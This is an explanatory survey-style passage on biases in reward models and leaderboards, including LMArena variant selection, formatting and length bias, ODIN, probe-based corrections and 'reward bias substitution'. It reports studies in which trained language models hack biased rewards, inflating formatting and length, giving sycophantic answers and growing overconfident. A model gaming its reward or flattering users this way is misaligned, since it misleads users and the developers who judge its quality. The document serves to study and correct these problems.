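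Arena lets developers test several variants of a model before release, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and they can then release the one that scores best. Critics argued that picking the best of many variants could add 100 points or more. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain raises a 50% chance of winning to about 51.6%, and LMArena says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

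Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters like the model's style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That model was among those that dropped when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji. LMArena made this adjustment only after it had thought to measure those features, and a developer can always look for appealing features that no leaderboard measures yet.

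*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in the prompt. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, so no statistical adjustment can find the right length for it. In the paper's version of AlpacaEval, each prompt has a word limit, and an answer that exceeds it automatically loses. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

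## Correcting the reward model

A leaderboard adjustment only has to be accurate for answers that models have already written, but a reward model must also be accurate for answers that a language model will write during training. Training makes overvalued answers more common, so an error too rare to affect a ranking can end up affecting the score of every answer. Suppose a reward model scores answers with bold text 1 point too high, and 2% of answers contain bold text. The average score is then 0.02 points too high. If the language model learns to use bold text in every answer, the average becomes 1 point too high.

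In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models with rewards in which they had planted biases. When the reward favored certain words or answers that praised themselves, it kept rising after an unbiased version of the same reward had stalled or begun to fall. This did not happen in two of the eight settings, and the researchers suspect that the models there produced the favored behavior too rarely for training to reinforce it.

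### A few hundred biased comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little biased data it takes to give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. They started with comparisons based on GPT-4's scores and deleted all those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, always marking the formatted one as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version in 200 new pairs of each kind:

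| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In a dataset of 70,000 comparisons, 0.7% is only 490. The effect might be smaller in ordinary data, because the researchers had removed all the other formatted answers, including any that lost. But ordinary data contains far more than 490 pairs in which the formatted answer won.

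Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with a reward model that favored both formats. Models that repeatedly wrote new answers and had them scored used more bold text and lists than a model trained on a single batch of scored answers. One round with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as a single batch of 60,000, and later rounds increased the effect.

### Subtracting a length penalty

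The simplest correction for length takes a fixed amount off the reward for every token:

corrected reward = reward − penalty × number of tokens

If a reward model adds 0.002 per token, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the bonus. A penalty of 0.003 per token would make an answer score 0.3 lower than an equally good one that is 300 tokens shorter.

In practice the bonus is not constant. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length can keep changing during training, because the language model's answers change. They therefore tuned the penalty by trial and error. For each trained model, they plotted the length of its answers and how often it beat its starting version, then compared models at the same length. The penalty helped, but less than their own method did.

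### Scoring quality and length separately

ODIN trains a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. A second training objective pushes the quality score's correlation with the number of tokens toward zero and the length score's correlation toward one. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone. Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

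Later attempts to repeat ODIN's benefit had mixed results, according to Lamparth and colleagues' survey of corrections. In one, the model trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected model and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). In another, the ODIN model's length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected model. That ODIN model did worse than before any reinforcement learning, so the attempt may simply have gone wrong.

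Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting, which is harder because most answers contain no bold text. In many training batches there is nothing to correlate with the quality score. Their solution was to group the pairs that contain the format and to skip the correlation objective for the rest. The last four columns show accuracy on a standard test, leaving out pairs that formatting could have decided:

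| Training | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted answers deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the formatted answers also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by several points. Without grouping, correcting for bold text alone at the same strength lowered accuracy on hard chat to 60.9%.

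### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models without retraining them. To find the internal signal for length, they took correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems and had a language model write wordier versions. They recorded the reward model's activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the score, at the end of each answer. The average for wordy answers minus the average for short ones gives a direction, which they call a probe. When the reward model scores a new answer, the correction removes the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

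new activations = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the original activations, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the correction removes everything along the direction. If the last step from activations to score is linear, the correction amounts to subtracting a penalty from the score, based on the reward model's internal measure of wordiness instead of a token count.

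Fein and colleagues tested one older reward model and four recent ones. An unbiased model should pick a right answer over a wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). The older model favored wordy answers. Several of the recent ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The correction narrowed the gap in accuracy between short and wordy right answers in both cases. On a broader set of answers, it cut the correlation between the older model's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07.

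They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers, which is closer to how developers use reward models. For four of the five models, the picks made with the length correction beat the uncorrected picks in 51.5% to 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons. The correction made the fifth model's picks worse, and they won 46.2% of the time.

The same procedure reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five models and position bias in three. For position bias, the researchers moved the correct answer around in a list of options. The best strength depended on the model. In one test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and whether it had picked that answer on its own. For one model, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times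 that. For another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength and dropped to 0.10 at full strength.

The corrections barely reduced general accuracy. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, the average was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after correcting for length or position, 70.1% after correcting for hedging, and 69.3% after applying all three corrections together.

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. The activations apparently do not separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones.

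Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as a bias that resists correction. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with other models' writing, and found that all five reward models favored some models' styles over others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

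### When shorter answers become overconfident

Removing one bias can also make another worse. Zhang and colleagues noticed this in a public reward model that its developers had retrained to reduce several known biases, but not formatting bias. The model scored the version with a list higher in 68.5% of pairs before the retraining and in 84% afterward.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their main example is the training run mentioned earlier, in which a length penalty made a small language model more confident. The model had 3 billion parameters and trained for 600 steps, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each row of the table averages four runs:

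| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia questions right | Multiple-choice questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

Under the heavier penalty, trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Neither change appeared without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them. Length and multiple-choice accuracy looked satisfactory, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes.

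Hedging is a plausible explanation. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure. But the researchers did not test this directly, and accuracy fell much further than confidence rose, so something else may have contributed. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Under the heavier penalty, the 95% interval for accuracy was 29% to 52%, and under the lighter one, most changes were too small to be sure of.

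Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, but a length penalty could still favor it, because sycophantic responses can be shorter. In about 14,000 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that those endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

Their other experiments tested two published length corrections on five reward models, again by picking the best of 64 answers. One was Fein and colleagues' probe. The other was a calibration method, published in 2025, that estimates how the score rises with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On one set of prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, though, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation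 changed sign for three of the models.

The difference matters because training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose coding questions get long answers with high scores and requests for jokes get short answers with low scores. Length and score are then correlated across prompts, even if the reward model is indifferent to length within each prompt. Subtracting the overall trend would penalize longer answers where there had been no bias. After the calibration, one reward model picked correctly on mathematics problems 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%. The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in these tests, so the losses could come from substitution or from overcorrection.

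### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The correction's effect in training depends on how features correlate in the language model's own answers, and those correlations may not appear in the test set.

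Their proof uses a simple case. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality matters. The correction removes length. After training, the average of each other feature changes by:

change = −optimization strength × correlation with length

The correlation is the one found in the language model's answers before training. With an optimization strength of 1, four language models could respond to the same corrected reward like this:

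| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The first two columns are correlations. All four rows use the same reward model and test set, so their test scores are identical.

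Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction under optimization, either by picking the best of many answers or with a short training run. Developers should report what happens to real quality and to features they did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two language models from different families and report the spread of scores before and after the correction, since changing the scale affects training but not test accuracy.

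None of the 30 published corrections in the survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, though this does not mean they failed. Twelve improved the trained model by some measure of quality, but their developers had not checked enough other features.

### Losing useful detail

A correction can remove too much whenever the unwanted feature is partly a sign of quality. Suppose every extra 100 words usually adds 0.3 points of useful detail and 0.2 points of unearned appeal. The reward model learns a bonus of 0.5 per 100 words, and a correction that makes the score independent of length removes all of it. An answer with 300 extra words of typical usefulness then scores the same as the short one, although it is worth 0.9 points more. The comparisons show only the total of 0.5, so the developer cannot tell from them that the correction should remove only 0.2.

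The survey by Lamparth and colleagues describes attempts to correct reward models by balancing their training data by length. In a 2024 experiment, the reward model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When a second group tried the same approach, the resulting language model lost 45% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and won 25%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning.

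The second group, Bu and colleagues (2025), got better results by keeping ODIN's length score and learning how much weight to give it for each prompt, so the reward model can still favor longer answers when a prompt asks for a detailed explanation. Their model won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers were about an eighth shorter.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of a correction if quality falls after it is applied. If quality improves at half strength, the original correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

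### Who decides what counts as a bias

These methods for correcting a reward model all require someone to specify the bias first. A length penalty needs something to count, ODIN needs a measure for its second score, and a probe needs pairs that differ in the chosen feature. *SteerRM* (2026) also relies on such pairs. It suppresses internal features that respond to style, which raised accuracy on the hardest part of one test by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) resets neurons associated with five known biases and leaves others, such as a preference for lists, to future work. The remedies in earlier sections have the same limitation: retraining on counterfactual pairs, the minimal penalty on agreement, and weights for individual comparisons.

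Nobody would think of every fault in advance. Another team audited the reward model used in Lamparth and colleagues' training run and found that it rewarded triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

Software can help find biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, checked them against altered versions of the answers, and identified six likely biases. Three reward models retrained on data built from these biases did better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general ability. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict which answer wins, without a preset list, and found that length was one of them.

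A feature can predict winning without being a bias. In the safety portion of the test data, the strongest predictor that *UNMASK* found was an apologetic refusal, which had 161 times the odds of being in the winning answer. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so correcting for this feature would make the reward model worse. The search can also miss features outside its vocabulary. On questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

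Some methods correct a reward model without naming specific biases. One approach in the survey adds training pairs that match answers with prompts they were not written for, which discourages the reward model from rewarding features that look good whatever the prompt. The approach raised a language model's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% but lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. It is unlikely to remove sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. Averaging several reward models helps when their errors differ, but not when they share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries.

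*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factors behind genuine preferences can be recovered even without a measure of the bias. The proof assumes that the text arises from genuine and spurious factors in a particular way, but Lamparth and colleagues object that preference data cannot show that this assumption holds.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, aimed to stop training from exaggerating any preference. They used a language model to infer which qualities, such as conciseness or vividness, had decided each original comparison. During training, they assigned qualities to new prompts in the same proportions and instructed the model to write accordingly. The model's length-controlled win rate rose by 7.7 percentage points, about 2 more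 than with a standard method, and its answers lengthened less, even though the method does not target length. The method depends on a fixed list of 25 qualities and takes the original mix as the target, so if the annotators chose vivid answers too often, the trained model will write them too often as well.
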